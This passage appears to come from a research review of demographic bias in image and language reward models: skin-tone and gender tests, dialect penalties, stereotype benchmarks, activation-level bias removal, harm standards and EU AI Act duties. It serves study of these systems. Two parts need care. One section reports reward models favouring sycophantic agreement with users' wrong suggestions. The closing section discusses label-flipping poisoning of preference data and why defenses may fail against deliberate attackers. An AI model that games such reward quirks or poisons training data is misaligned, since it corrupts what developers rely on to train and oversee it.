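| LAION aesthetic predictor | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2° |
| PickScore | −0.051 | −0.008 | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | +0.014 | +0.016 | −0.2° | −1.3° |

The LAION predictor seemed to strongly favour darker skin in synthetic pictures, but it slightly favoured lighter skin in real faces, where selection no longer shifted skin tone noticeably. Testing only synthetic pictures would therefore have given the wrong direction for real ones.

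Xu attributes this to a "fidelity preference". On real faces, the LAION predictor and PickScore gave their highest scores close to the original picture and lower scores when Xu lightened or darkened the skin. To check whether the penalty was specific to skin, Xu applied the same lightness changes to everything except the skin. The resulting penalty was 0.81 times the skin penalty for the LAION predictor and 1.22 times for PickScore, and neither ratio differed significantly from 1. So these two models seem to penalise the editing rather than a particular skin tone.

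The explanation fits only some of the results. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures, and ImageReward penalized blur but rewarded a shift in color. Of the four models, only the LAION predictor penalized every kind of change that Xu tried on the real faces, and it penalized blur about six times as much as a change in skin lightness.

Xu also calls HPSv2 practically insensitive because its scores changed far less than the other models' scores. But the models use different scales, so the raw numbers aren't comparable. Best-of-four selection depends only on the order of the scores, and under that test HPSv2 shifted skin tone by 14 degrees in one direction and 4 in the other. HPSv2 was also the only model whose response differed reliably between ethnic groups. It tended to favour lighter skin on White and Middle Eastern faces and darker skin on Black faces. With about 30 faces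 per group, the test could easily have missed differences in the other models.

The reason for the gap between synthetic and real pictures is still unclear. Xu attributes it to the lighting and composition that SDXL happens to combine with different skin tones. But those stay fixed when a single picture is edited, so they can't fully explain an asymmetry within that picture. Perhaps SDXL made the faces too bright, so darkening them looked like an improvement. Xu's 54 pictures came from only three scenes and three random seeds, with six skin tones for each combination.

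The synthetic result is still relevant, even though it didn't carry over to real photographs. Real photographs are the right test for a model that filters training data, but a reward model that steers a generator scores synthetic pictures, so a quirk that appears only on those pictures is still a bias for that use.

Xu correctly says that these results "neither confirm nor refute" the findings of Abdel Magid and colleagues about race. Suppose a photograph of one woman scores 6.0 and a comparable photograph of another scores 5.5. If lightening or darkening the woman's skin lowers the score of either photograph by 0.1 points, both show a pure fidelity preference, but the first woman still scores half a point higher. Race also involves facial features and hair, which Xu left unchanged. Abdel Magid and colleagues had considered classifying people by skin tone but rejected the idea because skin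 tone varied too much with the lighting.

The study does give a reason to repeat the race experiments with photographs, since the matched images in those experiments were synthetic.

### What a filter keeps

The LAION aesthetic predictor helped to choose the pictures that early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined about 1.2 billion captioned images that the predictor had scored. Researchers often keep only images that score at least 6.5, which leaves about 625,000 of them, or one in 1,900.

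Taylor and colleagues measured whether a word appears more often in the captions of those images than chance would predict:

PMI = log(P(word and kept) / (P(word) × P(kept)))

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if the filter keeps captions containing a word at the average rate, positive if the rate is higher, and negative if it is lower. Of all the tested words for groups of people, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI. The filter kept fewer captions that mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims. Only nine of the remaining captions contained "transgender", and none contained "nonbinary".

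Unlike the experiments with matched images, this audit measures what a real filter did to real pictures, but it counts captions rather than the people pictured. Captions mentioning Asian or African people passed the filter more often than those mentioning Europeans, but Taylor and colleagues warn that people often don't say when someone in a picture is White. Results for the search term for White people are especially hard to interpret because it also matches white dresses and white walls.

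The audit also can't separate the effect of who is pictured from the effect of the type of picture. Captions that mention women may often belong to professional portraits, and those that mention transgender people to news photographs. In either case, the filter changes who appears in the training data, which is what matters to people the generator later draws badly. But reducing a preference for studio lighting would require a different remedy from reducing a preference for women.

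Their test on art has a similar problem. Of about 249,000 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, and none of them came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. The predictor scores realistic flat pictures much higher than objects, which explains at least part of the cultural difference that Taylor and colleagues see as a preference for Western and Japanese art. Greek and Roman art had the lowest typical score of any department, and only one of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects reached 6.5.

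A preference for realism is unsurprising given how the model was built. About 60% of its training images were photographs from an English-language competition site, rated by the site's members. Most of the rest were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the 50 most active enthusiasts supplied 87% of those ratings. LAION's founder chose the final design partly by judging the results by his own taste.

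### Unequal scores without a direction

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested fairness more simply in *MJ-Bench*. They edited pictures of people in 80 occupations to vary age, race, gender, nationality and religion, and checked whether a model gave every version nearly the same score. The middle column below shows how often two versions scored within a set margin of each other. The last column shows how often the same model scored a normal picture clearly above a distorted or blurred one.

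| Model | Demographic versions scored alike | Flawed picture scored clearly lower |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-v2 | 68.7% | 7.5% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 61.4% | 69.6% |
| CLIP | 57.4% | 34.4% |
| HPS v2.1 | 55.0% | 67.3% |
| ImageReward | 40.9% | 63.5% |
| PickScore | 31.0% | 83.8% |

PickScore looks the least fair of the six models, but it is also the best at detecting flawed pictures. BLIP-v2 looks the fairest and barely distinguishes flawed pictures from good ones. The fairness figure in the middle column partly measures how far apart a model's scores tend to be, since a model that gave every picture the same score would get 100%. PickScore's low figure may therefore reflect its wide score margins as well as how it scores pictures of different people.

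Chen and colleagues also report two measures that divide the spread of the scores by their average. But adding ten points to every score would make a model look fairer on these measures without changing any of its preferences.

None of these measures shows which group scored higher, so a model that always favored women could get the same result as one that always favored men, or one whose scores varied at random. The benchmark can flag a model for closer study, but it can't support a claim that PickScore favors any particular group.

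How often a model scores demographic versions alike doesn't predict very well how biased a generator tuned with its feedback will be. Chen and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with feedback from six models and asked people to rank the results for bias. The generator tuned with HPS v2.1 ranked second least biased, ahead of the one tuned with GPT-4-vision, even though GPT-4-vision had scored demographic versions alike 79% of the time.

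### A more decisive test

To settle whether reward models change the race of people in pictures, researchers could start from ordinary random noise instead of noise found with CLIP. They would have to generate many pictures to get enough people from each group, which is why Abdel Magid and colleagues chose to search for noise with CLIP. People who didn't know which picture came first would then label the person's apparent race and gender. The researchers would also run the same number of steps with a reward that has nothing to do with people but changes the pictures by about as much. Any drift in race or gender that appeared with both rewards would come from the generator.

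The scores still need to be compared with human choices. Researchers could show people the same matched pairs, both photographs and generated images, and ask which they prefer. If people split evenly between a man and a woman but the reward model picks the man two thirds of the time, the model has learned a bias that those people don't share. If people also pick the man two thirds of the time, the model has reproduced their preferences accurately, and whether that is acceptable is a separate question.

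Even that would not show where a preference came from. To find out, researchers would need to compare each reward model with the network it started from, then retrain it on a version of the dataset in which images of men and women, or of different ethnic groups, win equally often when compared with each other. HPSv2.0 would be a good first model to test, since its starting network and dataset are public and its gender score moved furthest. If the score stayed near 0.60 after balancing, the cause would have to be something other than the results of those comparisons, such as the kinds of pictures in which men and women appear.

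## Which groups do language reward models disadvantage?

Language reward models are less accurate on text in African American Language than on the same text in mainstream English, and many favor sentences that repeat stereotypes about gender and occupation. Other results depend heavily on how researchers word the test and which language model the reward model was built from. The studies compare answers in two dialects, answers to opinion surveys, or sentences about different groups.

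### African American Language

African American Language has its own grammar and pronunciation, so a speaker might leave out "is", for example. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, into the dialect using automatic rules for grammar and spelling. They then scored both versions with 17 reward models.

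All 17 reward models were less accurate on the pairs translated into African American Language, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average). The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, the prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's phone. The reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave the PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but scored the answer with the PIN higher when the text was in African American Language.

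Mire and colleagues also checked whether models scored the same answer higher in mainstream English or in African American Language. On the translated text, all 17 models favored mainstream English, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, mostly tweets, six models significantly favored mainstream English, nine favored African American Language, and two favored neither.

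Part of the large gap may be a penalty for awkward translation. In an earlier test of the spelling rules, speakers of African American Language rated the results only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A dialect classifier scored the translated answers 0.10 for the dialect, compared with 0.06 for the originals and 0.39 for text people had written in it. The test on tweets has a different weakness, because the reward models had to score the tweets as answers to an empty prompt.

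The models gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language, and by nearly as much as when the prompt was in mainstream English. Training with these scores would therefore discourage a chatbot from replying in the user's dialect. Some users may prefer replies in mainstream English, as Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect. But the models' lower accuracy is a disadvantage regardless of which dialect users want the chatbot to use.

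*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found no uniform penalty for African American Language. Eight of the ten reward models tested scored it differently from standard English on average, but all ten favored standard English on some tasks and African American Language on others.

### Whose opinions do reward models match?

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions from Pew Research. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle used the softmax function to turn the scores into percentages. For each question, the match with a group is:

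match = 1 − (distance between the two sets of percentages / largest possible distance)

If the model's percentages are 60% yes and 40% no, and 80% of the group said yes, the match is 0.8. Elle averaged these matches over all questions for each of 60 groups.

The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They were a worse match for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The groups' ranking was similar across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Elle takes this as a sign that reward models consistently favor certain groups.

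However, the measure itself may produce some of that agreement. A reward model that scored every answer equally would split 50 to 50 on a yes-or-no question. Its match with a group that split 55 to 45 would be 0.95, but its match with a group that split 90 to 10 would be only 0.60. Models that score answers almost equally would therefore all seem to favor the groups whose members disagree most.

Elle also prompted the models to take a particular group's view, using a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the group's defining trait with its answer filled in. Most models matched the group better without these additions. Developers therefore can't assume that prompting will make one reward model represent different groups. Most of the data dates from 2024, however, and newer models might respond better.

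The study also tested for stereotypes. One benchmark, BBQ, includes a question about who planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene. Unless the text gives more information, the right answer is "unknown". Two of the reward models tended to choose the stereotyped answer, and two others tended to choose "unknown". The models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

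On a second benchmark, StereoSet, three of the seven models were about as likely to choose an irrelevant sentence as a relevant one. Their language comprehension may have been too poor for the benchmark to measure their bias.

### Opposite biases that cancel out

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, avoided this problem by focusing on five models that do well on RewardBench. They also tested a wider pool of 27 models: 16 dedicated reward models and 11 language models whose implied scores can be used as rewards.

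Each StereoSet item starts with a sentence such as "My professor is a Hispanic man" and offers two continuations. One says he came to the country illegally, and the other says he is a legal citizen. The table converts the results into the share of pairs in which the model preferred the continuation that goes against the stereotype, so an even split would be 50%.

| Reward model | All pairs | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
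|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 49% | 36% | 42% | 57% | 60% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 47% | 37% | 39% | 56% | 56% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 46% | 33% | 39% | 54% | 54% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 45% | 36% | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| InternLM2-7B | 59% | 48% | 52% | 67% | 67% |

Skywork-8B looks neutral overall only because it favors stereotypes about gender and profession and disfavors those about race and religion. Its overall figure also depends on how many questions of each kind StereoSet contains. Without the race questions, which make up nearly half of the test, that figure would be 42%. The religion column is less certain because it covers only 78 pairs.

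The gender result also holds in the wider pool. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes and none significantly favored the opposite. For race, seven favored stereotypes and seven opposed them.

InternLM2-7B seems the least biased of the five, but it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant, stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text, that share fell to 13%, and the share of pairs in which the model went against the stereotype fell from 59% to 45%. Its advantage over the other models therefore depended on the format of the test.

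### Why two tests of gender bias disagree

The researchers also used WinoGender, which pairs sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and the same sentence with "she". ArmoRM-8B preferred the female version 51% of the time, the most even result of the five models, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet.

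Such results can differ partly because the main WinoGender figure averages over occupations. A model that always preferred "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses could score exactly 50%, while StereoSet would count each of those preferences as a stereotype.

The tests also change different things. WinoGender changes one pronoun, while StereoSet changes a whole sentence about what someone is like or does. Changing the pronoun shifts ArmoRM-8B's scores by about as little as the numerical noise between runs, but the model can still score a stereotyped description higher.

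WinoGender results are also unstable. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed 9% to 32% of the models' choices and raised how often Skywork-8B preferred the female version from 27% to 39%. Even scoring the same text in a different batch size changed 2% to 20% of choices, so small differences on this test mean little. The StereoSet results for gender were more stable, and those that clearly differed from an even split kept their direction under the new wording.

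### Do the biases come from the labels or the base model?

A bias in a language reward model could come from the pretrained language model it started as (its base model), the preference labels, or the texts that annotators compared.

In the wider pool, models with higher RewardBench scores were more likely to avoid stereotypes about race and religion. But the pattern came from differences between families of base models and disappeared within families. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that the family predicts these biases better than the benchmark score. Reward models from different families often learn from different preference data, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of the data.

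In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, using the same preferences and settings. Each reward model then scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

Existing reward models built on Llama tend to favor words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favor words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The unmodified base models showed the same difference. In a controlled experiment, the gap was widest at the start of training and narrowed over roughly the first third, but remained after training on about 77,000 preference pairs.

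Training on roughly 100,000 preference pairs mostly closed the gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but those built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both. A large gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on over 630,000 pairs, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They put a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical answers. A reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit scored the woman's version higher than the man's about 90% of the time. Putting the woman's sentence in front of only the worse answer lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points.

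They repeated this with seven base models. Before preference training, the models' choices differed. For example, one strongly favored "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", and another favored the reverse. After training, the direction of the bias depended largely on the dataset. Nearly all the models trained on the Reddit data favored women over men and tended to favor Black people over other racial groups. The models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preferred answers with no statement of identity and tended to favor "white" over "black".

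This may come from the texts as much as from the labels. People wrote the Reddit answers, where personal remarks are normal, while language models wrote the HH-RLHF answers, where "I am a woman." would be strange. The test measures the effect of an unusual opening sentence, so it may not show how a reward model would treat a woman's ordinary writing.

The two studies are compatible if preference data overrides the base model mainly on features that the data contains. Reddit answers often include personal details, but few preference pairs bear on whether love is greater than freedom. Where the pairs carry no information, training should do little to change the base model's order. Christian and colleagues also adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may have preserved more of the base model than full training would.

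Other evidence suggests that both sources matter. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, even after the researchers accounted for the preference data. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models all preferred standard English continuations, even when the preceding text was in African American English. A reward model built on one of them could inherit that preference, but further training can reverse it. In *The Dialect Tax*, a reward model built on a plain version of Llama favored standard English by 0.41 points on average, while one built on an instruction-tuned version favored African American Language by 0.19.

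Preference data could add to the problem by containing little of the dialect. Mire and colleagues ran their dialect classifier on the public datasets behind 13 of their reward models and found average scores of only 0.05 to 0.08. This scarcity could explain the lower accuracy even if no annotator rejected the dialect.

### Who labels text preferences?

For most datasets, the public knows little about the annotators. Mire and colleagues name PRISM as a notable exception. This 2024 dataset records its participants' demographics in detail.

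Companies also disclose little. Google's first Gemini report says the company considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity when collecting some data. But *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that this may not apply to preference data. It found nothing specific about how Google trained or screened annotators, how many preferences it collected, or whether it filtered them.

OpenAI said more about InstructGPT, its 2022 model that popularized RLHF for chatbots. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI tended to reject prospective annotators who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases, and they described the result as alignment to their own preferences. Like the agreement checks for image annotators, this screening may narrow the range of views among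 annotators.

Consistency checks can change the labels too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted the average rating by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The removed annotators' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. If they had differed from the rest only in carelessness, removing them should mostly have reduced noise.

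Some labels don't come from hired annotators. The Reddit dataset that Kumar and colleagues used infers preferences from upvotes, so its annotators are the users who voted. Language models supply some other judgments. For example, INF-ORM-70B learned from pairs in which GPT-4o had rated how much better the chosen answer was.

### Removing a bias from inside the model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the rankings, for biases such as favoring confident answers or penalizing long ones. They then tried to remove these biases without retraining the models.

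A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, from which its last layer calculates the score. To find the part of the activation that tracks uncertainty, the researchers used pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an admission of doubt. They then calculated:

p = average activation of uncertain answers − average activation of direct answers, rescaled to length 1

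corrected activation = activation − (p · activation) × p

Here p is a direction in activation space, and p · activation measures how far an answer's activation lies along it. The second line sets this value to zero for every answer, so the last layer can't use it to raise or lower the score. The same method works for any bias that lies mostly along a single direction.

Before the correction, adding an expression of doubt to the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The correction reduced this penalty in all five models. It also reduced length bias. The oldest model had favored long answers, while several newer ones had penalized them, probably because their developers had tried too hard to remove the original bias. Three models became less sensitive to the position of an answer in a list. With all the corrections combined, average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell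 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The correction failed for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The researchers picked questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, because the same direction carried useful information.

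A preference for the writing styles of particular language models also seemed too complex for this method. Its correlation with the scores averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles.

Fein and colleagues did not test the correction on demographic groups, and they expect fairness to be one of the harder cases. Finding a direction for dialect would require pairs of answers that differ only in dialect. A direction found with the machine translations from *Rejected Dialects* would probably also capture awkward phrasing, and removing that direction could make the reward model worse at recognizing bad writing. Pairs written by speakers of the dialect, as ordinary prompts and answers, would be a better starting point, and Mire and colleagues suggest that future researchers collect them.

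## What counts as harm, and who bears it?

Skewed scores can harm people in at least two ways. Representational harm comes from how a system shows a group, or from its failure to show it at all. Women bear this harm when noise optimization with PickScore adds more bare skin to pictures of them than to pictures of men, and Black people bear it when optimization with HPS changes most pictures of them to show White people. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some users than for others. For example, the error rate of language reward models is about 4 percentage points higher on African American Language, on average. If a chatbot used one of these models to pick the better of two answers, speakers of the dialect would get the worse answer about four more times in every hundred.

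These harms affect both users and people who never use the model. Someone who gets bad answers from a chatbot may notice and can switch to another one, but a woman who has never used an image generator can't opt out of how it shows women. The harm to her is the same whether an attacker planted the preference or nobody intended it.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also mention allocational harm, in which a system gives some groups less of something valuable, such as jobs or loans. An image generator might contribute to this harm indirectly if its pictures influence people who make hiring decisions.

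### One hundred doctors

Whether a set of images is skewed depends on what it should have looked like. Suppose 40% of real doctors are women, but a generator given the prompt "a doctor" shows women in only 10 of 100 images. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) found a similar share for SDXL in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. A developer then tunes the generator with a reward model, and 40 of the next 100 images show women. A shift of this size is realistic, since tuning with HPSv2.1 took a video generator from 90% men to 61%.

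| Standard | Verdict on 40 women | Verdict if tuning had left 10 women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every group | Skewed toward men, 10 women too few | Skewed toward men, 40 women too few |
| Real-world shares | No skew | Skewed toward men, 30 women too few |
| Independence from attributes the prompt doesn't mention | Skewed toward women, because the reward added 30 | No skew |
| Fidelity to the request | No fault if every image shows a doctor | No fault if every image shows a doctor |

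A hundred images are barely enough to distinguish some of these standards. If a generator drew women half the time on average, about 6% of 100-image sets would still be split 40 to 60 or more unevenly by chance.

### Equal shares or real shares?

The best argument for equal shares is that generated pictures should not pass on the results of past exclusion. If medical schools once turned women away, a generator that copies the current share of women doctors will keep showing the effect. Equal shares also work for prompts like "a happy person", for which no employment statistics exist.

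The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a group. AlDahoul and colleagues made a version of SDXL that draws six racial groups about equally often. They fine-tuned 12 sets of weights, one for each combination of race and gender, and the system picks one at random. Because they merged East Asian and Southeast Asian people into a single category, the two groups together get about 17% of the images. If they were two separate categories out of seven, they would get about 29%.

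Adding diversity to every prompt can also go badly wrong. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) recall in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* that Google's Gemini drew indigenous people in German Second World War uniforms.

Images that match the real demographics of a job don't mislead anyone about who does it, but a developer has to choose which figures to match, and the prompt often doesn't settle that. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared 8,000 images from four versions of Stable Diffusion with US labor statistics. For "cleaner" they used 46% women, which combines janitors (about 29%) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%). The prompt "doctor" has the same problem, since only 22% of US surgeons are women. Matching real demographics also preserves present inequality, and it would require images of thieves to match crime statistics.

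The images often fail both standards. Women are 48% of US scientists in the statistics that Gupta and Brown used, but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the images. The teachers drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium fail only one standard, because 55% of them were women, which is nearly an even split but 19 points below the real share.

### Judging the reward or the request

Abdel Magid and colleagues hold reward models to the independence standard, under which a measure of image quality should not depend on race or gender unless the prompt specifies them. This separates the reward model's effect from the generator's existing behavior, and a developer can test whether a reward model meets the standard by swapping one attribute in a picture. The main difficulty is that a reward model can meet the standard while leaving the generator's existing bias in place. The standard also gives poor guidance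 when a prompt implies an attribute without mentioning it, as "a medieval pope" does.

Judging a generator by its fidelity to the prompt lets the user, who knows what the picture is for, decide what it should show. If someone asks for a female doctor and gets a man, the generator has plainly failed. But most prompts leave gender and race open, and fidelity is no guide there. Cai and colleagues point out that a test of whether a doctor appears in a video won't flag a system whose doctors are all White men.

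A developer could combine these standards by following every explicit request, requiring the reward model to ignore whatever the prompt leaves open, and separately deciding what demographic mix the generator should produce by default. For that default, the developer must still choose between equal and real-world shares, and a technical benchmark can't determine which is right. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which measures stereotyped defaults, explicitly avoids defining a correct demographic mix.

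### What users prefer

Richter and colleagues asked 719 Americans to estimate the share of men or women in groups such as CEOs, nurses and thieves, and included unrelated questions to hide the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people from one of the groups, with between zero and ten women, and judged which mix was appropriate.

On average, both men and women chose a gender mix close to their estimate of the real one. For CEOs, the average choice was about 14 points closer to an even split than the estimate. Only 5% of participants wanted an even split where they believed the real one was uneven, and 12% wanted to show the less common gender more often than the other. Another 14% wanted to show only the more common gender, which is more skewed than they believed the real split was.

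Richter and colleagues conclude that users want pictures to reflect reality as they perceive it, but add that this doesn't settle what is fair. Those perceptions may be wrong. Participants estimated, on average, that 20% of CEOs are women. The share is about 10% for the 500 largest US companies, according to Richter and colleagues, and 31% for all US chief executives in the statistics that Gupta and Brown used. If skewed pictures can change what people believe, an image generator that matches those beliefs could confirm a mistake it helped to cause.

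### Do skewed pictures change what people believe?

Several experiments suggest that AI-generated pictures affect people's beliefs about social groups, at least briefly. AlDahoul and colleagues showed Americans six AI-generated pictures of people in a profession, either six men or three men and three women, then asked what percentage of that profession were men. Similar experiments asked about the share of White people in a profession, Middle Eastern men's beards and Middle Eastern women's headcovers.

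Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw the stereotyped sets gave higher estimates on three of the four questions, and those who saw the varied sets gave lower estimates on all four. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist made no significant difference.

AlDahoul and colleagues count a lower estimate as less bias, but a lower estimate is more accurate only if people's estimates were too high to begin with. Participants also answered right after seeing the pictures, so they may have been recalling the six faces rather than revising a lasting belief.

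Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested shorter exposures. Their participants repeatedly chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for a second and a half, and 85% of the pictures showed White men.

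Afterward, participants chose the White man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. These changes differ by about 7 percentage points, but with only 100 participants, the plausible range is 1 to 13 points. A follow-up experiment replicated the result. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effect lasts.

A study of ordinary web pictures offers a little evidence about how long such effects last. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), 423 Americans used Google to find either pictures or news text about 22 occupations, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Everyone rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women (−1) or men (1). The pictures were 0.42 more gendered than the text, but people's ratings were only 0.06 more extreme,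 about a seventh as much. Three days later, only the picture group showed significantly more bias than the control group on a test of unconscious associations. The researchers treat that result as suggestive because such tests are less reliable.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* reports a similar experiment with 459 people. Searching for pictures of occupations affected their hiring preferences as well as their beliefs about age and gender. The effect on hiring preferences is the closest any of these studies comes to showing allocational harm.

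None of the four studies compared a generator before and after reward steering. Viewers can't tell why a picture shows a man, so its effect should be the same whether the reward model or the original training data is responsible. But steering may change the mix of pictures much less than these experiments did. AlDahoul and colleagues compared all-male sets with even ones, whereas training on man-preferred labels took Cai and colleagues' video generator from 90% men to 98%. That is a change of 0.16 on the scale Guilbeault and colleagues used. If beliefs change by a seventh as much, the association with men would strengthen by about 0.02. The shift to 61% men with HPSv2.1 would weaken it by about 0.08. These are rough guesses, because beliefs may not change in proportion to the pictures, and seeing such pictures every day might affect people more than a single session does.

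Annotators whose beliefs have changed could also pass those beliefs into the next preference dataset. Glickman and Sharot demonstrated such a loop in a simpler task, where people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people called 53% of them sad. A network trained on those answers classified 65% of new sets as sad. New participants who saw the network's answers went from calling 50% of sets sad to calling 56% sad, while those who saw other people's answers didn't change significantly. The task involved no preference pairs, so the result makes such a loop plausible for preference data but doesn't show that one exists.

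### When the user wants something ugly

A reward model can also work against an explicit request. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that training generators toward one standard of beauty takes control away from users who want deliberately ugly, dark or unsettling images. Artists have often made such images. The reward model HPSv3 scores Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, while polished AI images can reach 10 to 15.

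In the main experiment, a vision-language model rewrote 300 ordinary captions to specify features such as poor lighting, clashing colors or a gloomy mood. Image generators made one image from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. The reward models then scored both images against the rewritten caption. The same vision-language model also judged which image better matched the rewritten caption, and its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

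| Model | Scored the better match higher |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 97% |
| CLIP | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| MPS | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

BLIP and CLIP had no preference training and did best, so the prompts can't have been too hard to understand. HPSv3 did worse than chance. When the prompt asked for an angry face, it also scored the angry face higher only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

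The effect on generators was less consistent. DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux tuned with HPSv2.1 and CLIP. About 64% of the time, its image for the rewritten caption matched that caption no better than its ordinary image did. But tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore caused no significant drop on this measure. Flux Krea, which a company tuned to its own team's taste, handled the unusual prompts better than the other Flux models. The problem seems to depend on which preferences developers use and how hard they optimize for them.

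Guo and colleagues contrast this with demographic bias, which they trace mainly to the data used before preference training. But preference training can also increase demographic bias, since HPSv2.0 favored men much more than the CLIP model it started from.

If most users want attractive pictures, a developer can reasonably produce them by default. Someone who types "a doctor" will probably be happy with a flattering, well-lit portrait, but that doesn't justify giving the same portrait to someone who typed "a badly lit photo of an exhausted doctor". Guo and colleagues argue that pleasing the majority shouldn't come at a minority's expense, and that a generator can serve both, citing Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image as examples. The people harmed are satirists, horror illustrators and anyone who wants an ordinary-looking face, since most of the reward models tested also favor attractive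 faces.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties on poisoning and bias for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must also take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce those biases.

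High-risk systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Neither duty applies yet, and a 2026 amendment postponed their start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI embedded in products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association.

A hiring tool built on a preference-trained language model would fall under both articles, because the Act counts any data used to fit a model's parameters as training data. An image generator used to illustrate magazines normally would not, even if it rarely showed doctors as women. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do not include Article 10's duty to correct bias.

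The same amendment makes it easier to audit systems outside the high-risk category. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it gives providers and deployers of any AI system or model a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The developer of an image reward model may therefore use such data to check the model's scores for bias, but is not required to.

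## Can corrupted preference data be detected, or its effect limited?

Developers can detect some corruption, especially if they already suspect a particular attribute, but no published test reliably finds a well-made attack. Defenses against random mistakes can make a deliberate attack more damaging. In most of the experiments, the attacker did not try to evade the defense, so the results may overstate how well the defenses work.

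### Asking more people

A second opinion can expose a flipped label when one output is clearly better, but in many preference pairs the two outputs are close in quality. Suppose 68% of people favor the same output in every pair, and an attacker flips 2% of the labels. By collecting enough extra votes on each pair, a developer could find every label that goes against the majority. Those labels would make up about a third of the dataset, but only one in 24 of them would be flipped, and the rest would be honest minority opinions.

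Wu and colleagues recommend collecting many labels for each pair and taking the majority vote, and dividing the work among many annotators so that each has a small share. About 70 people labeled the roughly 330,000 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, so four dishonest annotators could have corrupted nearly 6% of the pairs.

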